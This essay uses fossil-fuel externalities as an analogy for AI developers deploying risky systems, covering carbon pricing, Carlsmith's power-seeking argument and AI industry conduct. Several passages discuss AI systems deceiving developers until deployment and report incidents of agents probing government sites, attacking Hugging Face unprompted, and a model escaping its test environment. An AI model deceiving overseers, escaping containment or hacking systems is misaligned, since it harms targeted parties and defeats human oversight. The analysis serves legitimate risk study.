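# Fossil-fuel externalities as an analogy for deploying AI despite known risks

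## How burning fossil fuels puts costs on other people

Writers on AI risk sometimes compare AI companies to the people and firms that burn coal, oil and gas. Whoever burns the fuel gets the heat, power or profit, while most of the harm to the climate falls on others, many of them not yet born. By the same reasoning, a company might release an AI system it knows could do great damage, because it would collect the gains and bear only a small part of the loss. The argument takes its concepts from the economics of pollution, which is much older than climate policy or AI.

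### Private cost and social cost

In economics, an externality is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people other than the person who chooses it. The private cost of an action is the cost to the person who takes it, and the social cost is the cost to everyone, including that person. Someone who weighs only the private cost will do some things that leave people as a whole worse off, even if they mean no harm and calculate correctly.

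The classic account of externalities comes from the Cambridge economist Arthur Pigou in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), though he wrote of private and social "net product" instead. In the case he described, A does something for B, who pays for it, but A also harms C, who has no way to make A compensate. For example, a landowner preserves game, and rabbits overrun the farm next door. Smoke from factory chimneys damages buildings and vegetables, and townspeople pay for extra laundry and lamps.

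Pigou also counted good effects on other people, such as those of a lighthouse, which guides ships that nobody can conveniently charge a toll. He listed smoke under this heading because he was thinking of a factory owner who might pay to prevent it. The owner would help the whole town and receive almost nothing in return. Similarly, when a firm pays to cut its carbon dioxide emissions, nearly all of the benefit goes to other people.

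Pigou pointed out that a better contract between A and B cannot solve the problem, since C is not a party to it. The state can solve it by taxing the harmful activity or subsidising the helpful one. A Pigouvian tax equals the harm an action does to others, so that the decision-maker takes the harm into account. Ronald Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, disputed the tradition that followed Pigou. He argued that where the parties can bargain easily, they can settle the matter among themselves, and a tax may do worse. That is a serious objection when the parties are one factory and a few neighbours. But carbon dioxide affects about eight billion people, plus their descendants, and they cannot all negotiate with one another.

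### One tonne of carbon dioxide

Suppose a firm spends $100 on fuel, wages and everything else to make goods that sell for $150, and releases one tonne of carbon dioxide in the process. The social cost of carbon is the estimated money value of the harm done by emitting one more tonne. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023) estimates it at $190 for a tonne emitted in 2020, in 2020 dollars.

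| | The firm | Everyone, the firm included |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the goods | $150 | $150 |
| Fuel, wages and other inputs | −$100 | −$100 |
| Harm to the climate | about $0 | −$190 |
| Result | +$50 | −$140 |

The "about $0" figure is nearly exact. If the harm fell evenly on eight billion people, each person would bear $190 divided by eight billion, or a little over two millionths of a cent. If the firm had a million shareholders, together they would bear about two cents of the harm, against a profit of $50. Even that estimate is too high, because much of the harm will occur after the shareholders die.

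A tax of $190 a tonne would turn the firm's $50 profit into a $140 loss, so the firm would not burn the fuel. Another firm that made $250 from its tonne would pay the tax and carry on, as it should, because its gain is larger than the harm. The tax therefore stops only the burning that is worth less than the damage it does, provided that somebody knows roughly how large the damage is.

EPA reached its figure in four steps. Its economists projected population, income and emissions, then used a simple climate model to estimate how much warming an extra tonne would cause. They estimated the damage from that warming in dollars, including lost crops, illness and flooding, by averaging the results of three separate models. Finally, they discounted future harms, giving less weight to those further off.

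The agency thought the estimate was probably too low because it left out most of the damage from extreme weather and changes in rainfall, as well as possible tipping points in the climate. The range of results was also lopsided, with a small chance of a very large loss, known as a tail risk. Because of this risk, an earlier group of federal agencies had published a higher value alongside its averages, drawn from the worst few per cent of its results.

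The US government no longer uses its estimate of the social cost of carbon. Jeffrey Clark's *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154, Entitled "Unleashing American Energy"* (2025) told federal agencies that the government no longer maintains a uniform figure and that the occasions for putting a money value on emissions would be "few to none". Clark was then acting head of the White House office that reviews regulations. A month later, EPA proposed to repeal carbon limits on power plants. Its analysis put no price on the climate damage, according to Jean Chemnick's *EPA leaves social cost of carbon on the cutting-room floor* (2025). The agency finalized most of the repeal in September 2026, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Partial Repeal of the Carbon Pollution Standards*. Some states still use the idea. Michael Pope's *What exactly is the "social cost"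 of carbon emissions?* (2026) found it in a governor's new energy plan that October.

Clark's stated reason was uncertainty about matters including future economic growth, the right discount rate, and whether human emissions are changing the climate at all. The last is not a serious scientific doubt. The others are real difficulties, but it is less clear that they justify having no number. An agency that leaves a harm out of a cost-benefit analysis in effect values it at zero, which is a worse estimate than $190. In a 2008 ruling that EPA cites, a federal appeals court accepted that there was a range of values but held that the value of cutting carbon emissions "is certainly not zero".

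### Why carbon is harder than factory smoke

Factory smoke falls mostly on the surrounding town, where the people it harms can vote for the council that regulates the factory. But carbon dioxide mixes through the whole atmosphere and does the same damage wherever it is emitted, so EPA calls greenhouse gas emissions a "global externality". A government that counts only the harm to its own residents will miss most of the harm from its country's emissions.

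During the first Trump administration, EPA counted only damage inside the United States and estimated it at $1 to $7 a tonne, according to Global ELR's *EPA releases updated elevated estimates for the social cost of greenhouse gases* (2024). The Biden administration restored a worldwide figure of $51 in 2021. The $7 and $51 estimates both use a 3% discount rate, and comparing them puts the American share of the damage at roughly a seventh.

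EPA later judged the domestic figure too small, because the models behind it missed many of the ways damage abroad affects Americans. Floods in Thailand in 2011, for instance, cost the disk-drive maker Western Digital $199 million and interrupted car production in the United States. But even if the true share were three times as large, a carbon tax based only on a country's own losses would be less than half the full harm.

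The delay between emissions and harm makes the problem worse. EPA's projections run to the year 2300, and the people who will live with the consequences in 2150 cannot vote, sue, bargain or boycott anyone today. How much their interests count in the calculation depends heavily on the discount rate. At a constant 2% a year, $1,000 of damage a century from now counts as about $138 today. At 3% it counts as $52, and at 7%, the upper rate that EPA used in the first Trump term, it counts as just over $1.

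EPA's 2023 discount rates were not constant, but the starting rate still had a large effect on its results. The $190 estimate falls to $120 with a starting rate of 2.5% and rises to $340 with one of 1.5%. The change in discount rate also accounts for part of the increase from $51 to $190, according to E&E News's *4 things to know about EPA's new climate damage metric*. Climate science can't settle which rate to use, because the choice is partly a judgement about how much future people should count.

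Free riding means enjoying a benefit that others pay for without helping to pay for it. Suppose ten countries of equal size can each avoid a tonne of emissions for $50. Each tonne avoided spares the world $190 of harm, or $19 per country.

- A country that cuts alone pays $50, gets back $19 and is $31 worse off.
- If all ten cut, each pays $50, gets back $190 and is $140 better off.
- If nine cut and one does not, the one that holds out gets $171 for nothing, which beats the $140 it would have had by joining in.

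So each country is $31 better off if it keeps burning fossil fuels, whatever the others do, but if all ten keep burning them, each ends up $140 worse off than if all had stopped.

A single firm has less incentive than a country to cut emissions. It receives almost none of the benefit, and if it raises prices to pay for cleaner production, some of its customers will go to a rival that has not. The rival then burns part of the fuel that the first firm saved. A national carbon tax deals with this inside one country because domestic rivals pay it too. No authority can levy such a tax across countries, so governments have to rely on treaties, pressure and example.

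One reason the White House budget office gave in 2023 for counting worldwide harm in American rules was that other countries might follow the example, or at least keep up their existing efforts. Under Clark's 2025 guidance, by contrast, agencies are to count only domestic effects unless the law requires more.

### Emissions and carbon prices in 2026

Carbon dioxide emissions have stopped growing quickly, but they have not clearly begun to fall. The Global Carbon Budget's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects 38.2 billion tonnes from fossil sources for the year, 0.4% less than in 2025. It attributes the decrease to the spread of solar and wind power and to the conflict in Iran, which disrupted oil supplies and probably accounts for most of a 1.9% drop in emissions from oil. It does not call 2025 a peak. Deforestation and other changes in land use bring the total to 43.3 billion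 tonnes, slightly more than the year before. China, the largest emitter, produces 32% of fossil emissions, so about two thirds would remain even if it stopped emitting entirely.

Governments do use Pigou's remedy, but at prices well below the estimated harm. According to the World Bank's *Direct carbon pricing covers nearly one third of global emissions* (2026), 87 policies now put a direct price on just over 29% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. The average price is nearly $21 a tonne, twice what it was ten years ago. EPA estimated the harm from a tonne emitted in 2025 at $210, as listed in Cost of Carbon's *EPA Values for the social cost of greenhouse gases*. The average price is therefore about a tenth of the estimated harm, and some 70% of emissions carry no direct price. Carbon pricing raised $107 billion for governments in 2025. At $210 a tonne, a year of fossil emissions does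 about $8 trillion of damage, but this figure is rough because EPA's estimate applies to one extra tonne, not to the whole amount.

### The decision on the AI side

In the comparison with AI, the firm corresponds to a frontier developer, a company that builds the most capable AI systems of its time. Burning fuel corresponds to deployment, the point at which a system leaves testing and gains influence in the world. The fear is that the system may be misaligned, meaning that it may act on aims its developers did not intend. The most serious form is misaligned power-seeking, in which the system gains or keeps power in ways they did not intend. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had this danger in mind when he drew on the economics of externalities in 2021. The carbon dioxide from the data centres that run AI is a separate issue of ordinary pollution. A 2026 essay in *Resources*, a magazine of energy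 and environmental economics, briefly makes the comparison, arguing that the risk from AI is global and perhaps irreversible, and that no company has an incentive to slow down without federal rules. The essay also notes a difference in timing, since the worst climate damage is decades or centuries away, while some AI experts expect an AI catastrophe within several years.

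## Carlsmith's argument about the decision to deploy

Joe Carlsmith wrote *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) while working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that funded research on AI risk. He made the first version public in April 2021 and raised his estimate of the risk a year later. The comparison with climate change takes up only a few paragraphs of the long report and helps explain why anyone would release a dangerous AI system.

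### The six premises

Carlsmith was concerned with existential catastrophe, roughly an event that destroys most of the value humanity's future could have had. He described one way this could happen as a series of six claims about the years up to 2070, and gave each a probability assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Claim about the years to 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks such as science or strategy, make plans, and understand how power would help them | 65% |
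| 2. People have strong incentives to build such systems | 80% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| 5. The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
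| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplied together, these probabilities come to about 5%. Carlsmith asked readers not to rely heavily on the number. His central estimate varied between 1% and 10% with his mood, and more extreme inputs gave anything from 0.1% to 40%. In a March 2022 talk, *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, he said he had become more worried, especially about premises two to five. In May he added a note to the report putting the overall probability above 10%.

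Decisions to deploy matter most to the third and fourth premises. In explaining his 65% for the fourth, Carlsmith cited climate change as a reason for pessimism about international coordination, and noted that the greatest harms of failure would fall on the long-term future. But he also gave weight to the strong reasons companies and governments have of their own to prevent a trillion-dollar failure. He did not separately estimate how much of the risk comes from bad incentives.

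### Beliefs, pulls and pushes

Carlsmith imagines a company, laboratory or government deciding whether to deploy a system, test it further, retrain it or scrap it. The system is in fact misaligned and will seek power once it is in use. For simplicity, he treats the decision-makers as if they all thought alike.

The people deciding whether to deploy an AI system may not know that it is dangerous. Whether they know depends on how hard they have looked, how good their tools are, how closely their tests resemble real use, and whether they have seen such failures before. The system may also have deceived them, since one that seeks influence in the world has a reason to behave well until it is deployed.

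Several things pull them towards deployment:

- profit, and power for themselves, their company or their country
- the chance to cure diseases or solve other social problems
- prestige, and the excitement of scientific progress
- the need to keep up with a competitor, or the wish to deploy before someone else does.

Some of these still apply even if the decision-makers suspect that the system is misaligned. They might profit from it for a while before it misbehaves, or expect to contain the problem when it does.

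Decision-makers also have reasons not to deploy. An unsafe product may not sell, and a harmful one may bring lawsuits, regulation and a ruined reputation. The decision-makers may fear for themselves and their families, and they may also care about everyone else. Only altruism would lead them to weigh the full harm to society. The other motives lead them to weigh harm only so far as it affects them through customers, courts or the catastrophe itself.

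A developer's self-interest is sometimes enough to keep a harmful product off the market. In his talk, Carlsmith imagined a cleaning robot that killed the cat of every household that bought one. If the maker ever put the robot on sale, it would soon recall it. But that harm falls on customers, who can refuse to buy, whereas misaligned power-seeking could harm billions of people who never bought anything from the developer.

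Carlsmith's report describes an externality: deploying a system that might be misaligned can be rational for the developer and still very bad for society in expectation (weighting each outcome by its probability). For this to happen, the developer need only accept a level of risk that humanity as a whole, and future generations in particular, would refuse. "Climate change might be some analogy," Carlsmith wrote, because emitters' incentives also do not adequately reflect the social cost of their carbon.

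Competition can make this worse. Time spent on safety can't be spent on making systems more capable, so a company that would have been careful with a secure lead may neglect safety when a rival is close. The rival then has more reason to do the same. In the worst version, each company must keep accepting more risk or drop out. Careful companies can't fully solve this by staying careful, because the least careful may then advance fastest and end up with the most powerful systems. Carlsmith thought the extent of this race to the bottom in any given industry was an empirical question, and did not treat the race as inevitable.

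### Warnings that did not stop emissions

One reason for optimism is that weaker AI systems would probably misbehave first, while people could still correct them. An early system might lie to its developers or break out of a test environment. Carlsmith calls such episodes "warning shots" and thinks they would help, but he doubts they would be enough. Developers might fix only the visible symptom, for example by training a system not to tell lies that they can detect. More capable systems would also be better at predicting which misbehavior would be caught, so the warnings might become rarer as the danger grew. Some developers would carry on regardless, because they thought the risk was lower than others did or were willing to take more of it.

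Carlsmith uses climate change a second time to illustrate this last problem. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896. The issue began to reach the highest levels of government in the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s. More than 30 years later, the problem was still getting worse. Carlsmith attributes this partly to the number of actors involved, some of whom denied clear evidence, and partly to their incentives. He concludes that, at least in some cases, "'warnings' aren't enough". Emissions have since nearly levelled off, but that is still a poor response to such an old warning.

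Climate change may be an unusually weak kind of warning, though. For most of that history, climate change was a forecast, whereas an AI system that emptied bank accounts or killed people would be an event with victims. Covid-19 is probably a better test, since it was sudden and killed millions. When an audience member suggested in 2022 that the pandemic had galvanised people, Carlsmith replied that people he knew who worked on preventing the next one were disappointed by how little governments had done. He thought an AI catastrophe was more likely to happen because people knew about the problem and pressed ahead anyway than because it took everyone by surprise.

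### Differences that Carlsmith concedes

People who emit carbon suffer little harm from their own emissions, and that harm arrives late. Carlsmith accepts that AI could be importantly different. A serious AI failure might resemble the release of an engineered virus, which could quickly kill the people responsible. The harm might also be more direct than climate damage and easier to trace to its source. Being able to trace it matters legally because a court can act against a company whose system caused a disaster, but no one can trace a flood to one firm's tonne of carbon dioxide.

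One of Carlsmith's replies is that a single deployment may add little to the danger, either because the system is unlikely to misbehave or because it could do only limited harm. But small risks accumulate over time and across developers. If each of 100 deployments independently carries a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 9.5%. A developer that cancelled its own deployment would lower that chance only to about 9.4%, so its position is much like that of a country deciding whether to cut emissions alone.

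That calculation depends on the risks being independent. Carlsmith notes that safety may be correlated between systems, for instance because alignment turns out to be easy or hard for everyone. If all 100 systems were safe or unsafe together, the total risk could be close to 0.1%. But he also describes a catastrophe that is closer to how emissions work, in which many systems each do some damage and the damage adds up.

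Finally, Carlsmith replies that some people would knowingly risk their own deaths, especially in a war, a fierce race or a project that could bring enormous rewards. People have risked their lives for power, glory, ideology and scientific discovery. This seems right, though he expected such people to accept substantial risks but probably not overwhelming ones.

He also gives examples of industries and technologies where bad incentives did not lead to disaster. Drug companies gain a lot from being first to market, yet they have not competed by lowering safety standards ever further, possibly because markets, regulators and liability law set a high enough minimum. Nuclear accidents contributed to large cuts in nuclear power in countries such as the United States, which Carlsmith thinks plausibly did more harm than good. And people have held back from human cloning, mainly for ethical reasons.

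The drug example is less reassuring than it looks because the people a bad drug harms are usually its customers, so much of the harm is not external. Nuclear power is a closer match, since a meltdown harms strangers, but its restraints came after accidents that most people survived. AI also lacked the legal minimum when Carlsmith returned to the subject in early 2026 in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. He proposed that AI companies should have to argue for the safety of their systems in at least as much detail as the nuclear and airline industries, and have a neutral third party certify the result. He described this as "vastly more" than the law then required.

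### Whether shared danger removes the externality

The strongest challenge to the comparison is a comment that Matthew Barnett posted in June 2024 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who try to do good as effectively as possible. He was replying to *Navigating Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Barnes, 2024), a guide for donors from the charity Founders Pledge, which compared AI companies to chemical firms that pollute rivers. Barnett was not answering Carlsmith, but his objection applies to Carlsmith's argument too.

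Barnett argued that an existential risk threatens developers as well as everyone else, so it was unclear that fully rational and informed developers would have any incentive to race dangerously. He thought the main problem was ignorance. Developers might act unwisely, even with no incentive to act irresponsibly, because no one can easily predict the long-term effects of widespread AI use. The distinction matters in practice because a tax suits an externality, while more investigation suits ignorance.

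An invented example shows how far this objection applies. Suppose a deployment carries a 0.1% risk of killing all eight billion people, and each life is worth $10 million. The 1,000 insiders who decide whether to deploy will gain $1 million each, and the system is worth $100 billion to the world as a whole.

| | The 1,000 insiders | Everyone, the insiders included |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from deployment | $1 billion | $100 billion |
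| Expected deaths | 1 | 8 million |
| Expected loss | −$10 million | −$80 trillion |
| Result | +$990 million | about −$80 trillion |

The insiders know the risk, reason correctly and deploy. Each accepts an expected loss of $10,000 in return for $1 million. They bear only one eight-millionth of the expected loss, an even smaller share than the million shareholders bore in the carbon example. Even if lives outside the company are valued at $1 million each, the expected loss is about $8 trillion. A harm can therefore be almost entirely external even when it also falls on the people who cause it.

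Barnett's objection becomes stronger as the risk rises. With these numbers, deployment breaks even for the insiders at a risk of 10% and for the world at about one in 800,000. Between those levels, selfish and well-informed developers would deploy a system that is a bad bet for humanity, but above 10% they would stop for their own sakes.

In practice they would probably stop sooner, because a value of $10 million per life makes sense only for small risks. Someone who would take $10,000 to accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of death would usually want much more than $1 million for a one-in-ten chance, and might refuse any sum for certain death. If developers deploy a system that they believe has a 20% chance of killing them, indifference to strangers does little to explain the decision. They may want the benefits desperately, or they may think that a rival will impose the same danger whatever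 they do.

Developers who wrongly believe that a high risk is low fit Barnett's account better. But an externality may partly cause their ignorance. Suppose further testing would cut the risk in the example from 0.1% to 0.05%. That reduction is worth $5 million to the insiders and $40 trillion to everyone. If the tests cost $50 million, selfish insiders will skip them. Barnes expected companies to underinvest in safety, and finding out whether a system is dangerous is part of safety. Barnett's point is still good where no affordable test would show whether a system is dangerous.

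### What Carlsmith has said since

Carlsmith later prepared *Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI (shorter version)* for an essay collection from Oxford University Press. According to Riley Harris's *Summary* (2023), the essay puts this risk at more than 10% by 2070. Harris adds that the pressures that lead people to release a misaligned system would also make it harder to correct one already in use. An oil company has a similar incentive to keep running a refinery it has already built.

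In November 2025, Carlsmith announced that he was joining Anthropic, a frontier AI developer, to help design the character of its Claude models. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, where he spoke for himself and not for Anthropic, he put the chance that AI would destroy humanity's future in double digits. He said that Anthropic was not immune to the AI race and other incentives that could lead to catastrophe, and that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone alive.

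The same post partly supports Barnett. Carlsmith wrote that the direct benefits of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, did not justify the current risk of building it, and that the only viable justification was that someone else might build it anyway. In a footnote he added that this was probably true even for an entirely selfish person, who would do better to wait at least a few years while safety research improved. Grace (2026) similarly argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that going fast is "not clearly good, even selfishly". If they are right, well-informed developers would want everyone to slow down, and the failure to slow down comes largely from rivalry or false beliefs.

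Carlsmith's 2026 essay works out what this means for a race between two countries. Suppose the risk of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the other does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the other country is rushing, you have good reason to rush too. But if it is holding back, rushing raises the risk from 10% to 50%, and winning may not be worth that. So both countries might end up rushing, or both might wait, depending on what each expects of the other. Carlsmith compares this to a "stag hunt", a game in which each player wants to cooperate as long as the others do.

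Cooperation was harder for the ten countries in the emissions example, because a promise from the other nine gave no country a reason to stop burning fuel. In the AI example, a believable promise from the other side might be enough reason not to deploy. The shared danger that Barnett pointed to could make cooperation easier, though it does not remove the externality.

Carlsmith considers how long it would be worth delaying superintelligence if a safe version would eliminate other causes of death and extinction. About 0.75% of people die each year, so on a simple calculation delay benefits the living only while it cuts the risk from AI by more than about 0.75 percentage points a year. For civilisation as a whole, he assumes a 0.1% annual risk of extinction or similar catastrophe from other causes, so delay is worthwhile as long as it cuts the risk from AI by more than about 0.1 points a year.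 People alive today would then have reason to deploy superintelligence before doing so was in their descendants' interest, even if they all shared the danger equally.

Whether the players cooperate also depends on what they believe about the danger. Carlsmith points out that someone who thinks the danger is imaginary may rush ahead whatever others do, and may not even want an agreement for everyone to slow down.

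## Whether AI companies behave like oil companies

Carlsmith's comparison was about incentives, but other writers compare the companies themselves. They disagree about whether people who fear AI should treat its developers the way environmentalists treat oil firms.

### Safety researchers inside the industry

In a 2022 essay, the blogger Scott Alexander imagined that oil companies and environmental activists belonged to one friendly "fossil fuel community". People from Exxon and Greenpeace would go to the same parties, and Greta Thunberg might get bored of protesting and become a coal baron. He thought AI safety already worked like this. DeepMind and OpenAI, then the two biggest AI developers, had two of the biggest safety teams, and people worried about AI had helped found both companies. Anthropic began when some of OpenAI's safety researchers left to start a more cautious rival.

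Readers often asked Alexander why the safety movement didn't turn against the companies. He replied that a campaign of shame would do the most harm to the companies that responded to it, and others that cared less about safety would take the lead. Using made-up dates, he asked whether people would prefer OpenAI to build superintelligence in 2040, Facebook in 2044 or China in 2048. He admitted that a much longer delay might change the answer. The companies also paid for useful safety research and gave their safety teams access to the latest models. And the movement needed to recruit AI researchers, who might come to see it the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists if it turned against the companies.

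The question about dates has no real counterpart in the oil industry, because the climate gains nothing when a conscientious oil company takes customers from a careless one. Alexander's argument works only if a careful developer's AI would be much safer than a careless developer's. If neither knows how to control superintelligence, the extra four years matter more than who builds it first.

AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, published a reply to Alexander's essay, *Why Not Slow AI Progress?*, on its blog. The reply's simpler explanation for why the two camps mix is that both want a technological utopia and believe the best route to it is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as a human in all areas. They differ mainly over how hard it will be to make AGI safe.

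Most environmentalists do not share the oil industry's goal. Some want less economic activity, and many more want plentiful energy from sources such as solar and nuclear power. But a few accept that fossil fuels will remain in use and try to make them cleaner, for instance by scrubbing sulphur from coal smoke or capturing carbon. According to AI Impacts, AI safety researchers are like these "clean fossil fuel" environmentalists. This makes it unsurprising that some of them join or start AI companies, just as an expert on pipeline safety might found a fracking company.

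The reply called for an AI equivalent of alternative-energy developers. These people would try to cure diseases or produce cheap power directly, without assuming that someone must build AGI first. The idea is attractive, but such work is a much less complete substitute for AGI than alternative energy is for fossil fuels. Electricity from a solar panel runs the same kettle as electricity from coal, whereas a programme to cure one disease replaces only a small part of what companies hope AGI will do.

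### OpenAI's promise to be careful later

Alexander was more critical of OpenAI the following year, when it published a statement about its plans for AGI. *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (Alexander, 2023) compares the statement to an imaginary pledge from ExxonMobil to do everything environmentalists ask once climate change becomes a real threat. An environmentalist might be touched by the pledge, but then wonder why the company plans to carry on as usual until then.

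Alexander himself raised the objection that each bit of global warming does some harm, while AI may be fairly harmless until it reaches a certain level of ability. A reader of the essay put this more strongly, arguing that oil companies were already doing damage, while OpenAI had not yet risked killing everyone. The reader concluded that OpenAI would have a clear reason to change its behaviour once its research became dangerous.

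Alexander answered that even harmless chatbots use up time. Forecasters on Metaculus had expected superintelligence in about 2043, but after a burst of progress they moved the date to 2031. If they were right, researchers had eight years instead of twenty to learn to control it. Alexander suspected that the forecasters had overreacted, but the reader who disliked the Exxon comparison accepted that losing time was a real harm. As with carbon in the atmosphere, each company adds a little to a total that affects everyone.

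OpenAI argued that releasing weaker systems gradually would give society time to adapt. Alexander thought this would make sense if the company let people adapt to each system before releasing the next. But it released ChatGPT in November 2022, helped Microsoft launch a chatbot the following February and planned to announce GPT-4 within months.

Alexander guessed that OpenAI had a better argument in mind, which was that careful companies should race now and slow down later. If they are two years ahead of the careless ones, they can use up that lead only once, and researchers would learn more by spending those years studying dangerous AI than studying chatbots. He doubted that this would work, because rivals had quickly caught up with both DeepMind and OpenAI. The plan also relied on companies becoming more responsible just as their products became most valuable.

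Alexander still welcomed the statement, and suggested that OpenAI say exactly what would make it change course. ExxonMobil's pledge would mean more if it were legally binding and took effect when warming passed 1.5°C. OpenAI's charter contained roughly this kind of promise. If a safety-conscious rival came close to building AGI, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. Alexander asked who would decide whether a rival was close enough or safety-conscious enough.

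After Akash shared the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter suggested in reply that the movement give up its close ties to the AI industry and treat the companies themselves as the danger. Luke Kemp, who studies the collapse of societies, made the broader claim in a 2025 interview that a few powerful groups produce the risks from climate change, nuclear weapons and AI.

Kemp's claim fits AI better than it fits oil. Billions of people burn fossil fuels and would need other energy sources if they stopped, whereas only a handful of companies build the most capable AI. If having many actors slows the response to a danger, as Carlsmith thought, governments should find AI easier to control than fossil fuels.

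### What the companies tell the public

Critics of the oil industry say it understood climate change and misled people about it. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) examined how much one company knew, using 32 internal documents and 72 peer-reviewed papers by scientists at Exxon, which became ExxonMobil in 1999. Twelve documents from 1977 to 2003 contained a total of 16 global temperature forecasts, which the researchers compared with what happened.

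Ten of the company's 16 forecasts matched the observed rate of warming, within the margin of error. The 16 forecasts averaged 0.20°C of warming per decade, about the same as forecasts by academic and government scientists. Supran and his colleagues gave each forecast a skill score, where 100% is perfect and zero is no better than assuming that temperatures would stay the same. The company's forecasts averaged 67%. The forecasts that NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66%.

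In public, the company stressed doubt. Its chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote in 2000 that scientists did not understand the climate well enough to make "reasonable predictions". The company's own scientists had been making such predictions for more than twenty years, and had expected human-caused warming to become detectable in about 2000, give or take five years. In a 2005 television interview, Raymond said the science could not yet show whether humans were responsible, and brought up sunspots. His successor, Rex Tillerson, still spoke of uncertainty about the main causes in 2013. Two of the study's three authors have given expert help in lawsuits against oil companies, but others can check the forecasts and quotations.

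Unlike oil companies' leaders, the leaders of AI companies often warn people about their own products. For example, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and that it was unclear whether human institutions were mature enough to use it.

Some critics think these warnings serve the companies too. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, published by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, contrasts AI companies with cigarette makers. In 1953, tobacco executives decided to respond to evidence about smoking by calling for more research. He argues that AI executives instead draw attention to future catastrophes so that present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes look small. The warnings also suggest that only the companies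 can be trusted to manage such a powerful technology.

Kayser-Bril points out that Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models in March 2023, but none of them observed it. That September, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated the industry's language about extinction and praised its voluntary rules. A few months later she pushed to weaken the EU's AI Act.

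Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replied to this sort of argument in October. He said the warnings would be a very stupid corporate plot, and noted that independent experts were just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, more than half thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. Some people had left AI companies to speak out. Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing $2 million in shares by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI. Amodei was discussing the danger from superintelligence in 2013, when he did not work in technology and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed.

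This is good evidence that many of the warnings are sincere, but weaker evidence about their effect, since a sincere warning can still distract lawmakers. Kayser-Bril doubts that the executives secretly agreed on the strategy, and thinks they probably just noticed that talk of extinction worked. But he does not show that this talk caused the changes to the AI Act. His explanation also fits 2026 less well than 2023, because company leaders are now asking for slower progress on their own most valuable products.

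AI companies can more easily be candid about AI in general than about what a particular system has done. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, had behaved unexpectedly while searching US government websites that summer. But Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported a more serious allegation from Transluce, an outside evaluator, that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack into a Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed the allegation. Outsiders have even less chance to examine models that a company has not released. Exxon had a similar advantage over outsiders in 1982, when it marked a briefing on the greenhouse effect as proprietary and for company use only.

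### Slowing down when rivals do not

In July 2026, about 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that AI might soon automate AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for people to understand or control. They wrote that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow everyone down together.

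Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help*, reported that the signatories included senior executives at competing companies. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, commented that no actor was willing to stop unilaterally. The ten countries in the earlier example had the same problem with emissions.

In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies must make their models more capable more slowly. He had thought this made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, and studying them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. His earlier reasoning is close to the argument for slowing down later that Alexander attributed to OpenAI.

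Amodei was convinced that the time had come because AI was now speeding up AI development, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, an AI startup, without anyone asking them to. No one was hurt, but he feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

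Anthropic immediately committed to only one part of Amodei's plan, letting outside evaluators work inside the company and report incidents. This would make it harder to keep quiet about unreleased models. To limit the speed of progress, he looked to agreements among companies and then among countries, some of which would be legally difficult without government help. He wrote that coordination would give companies time for safety work without losing their commercial advantage. The economics of externalities would lead one to expect this, since a company may take some precautions alone but wants its rivals to share in the expensive ones.

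In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) wrote that the danger depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a model when something looks wrong. OpenAI's leaders see more good in competition. In *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), they credited it with driving progress and helping to prevent a concentration of power, though they also proposed limits on superintelligence.

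OpenAI has sometimes paused training without waiting for anyone else to do the same. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it paused training of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026. This was its second pause in three months, according to Condon, and the company expected to need more. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training earlier in the summer after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment.

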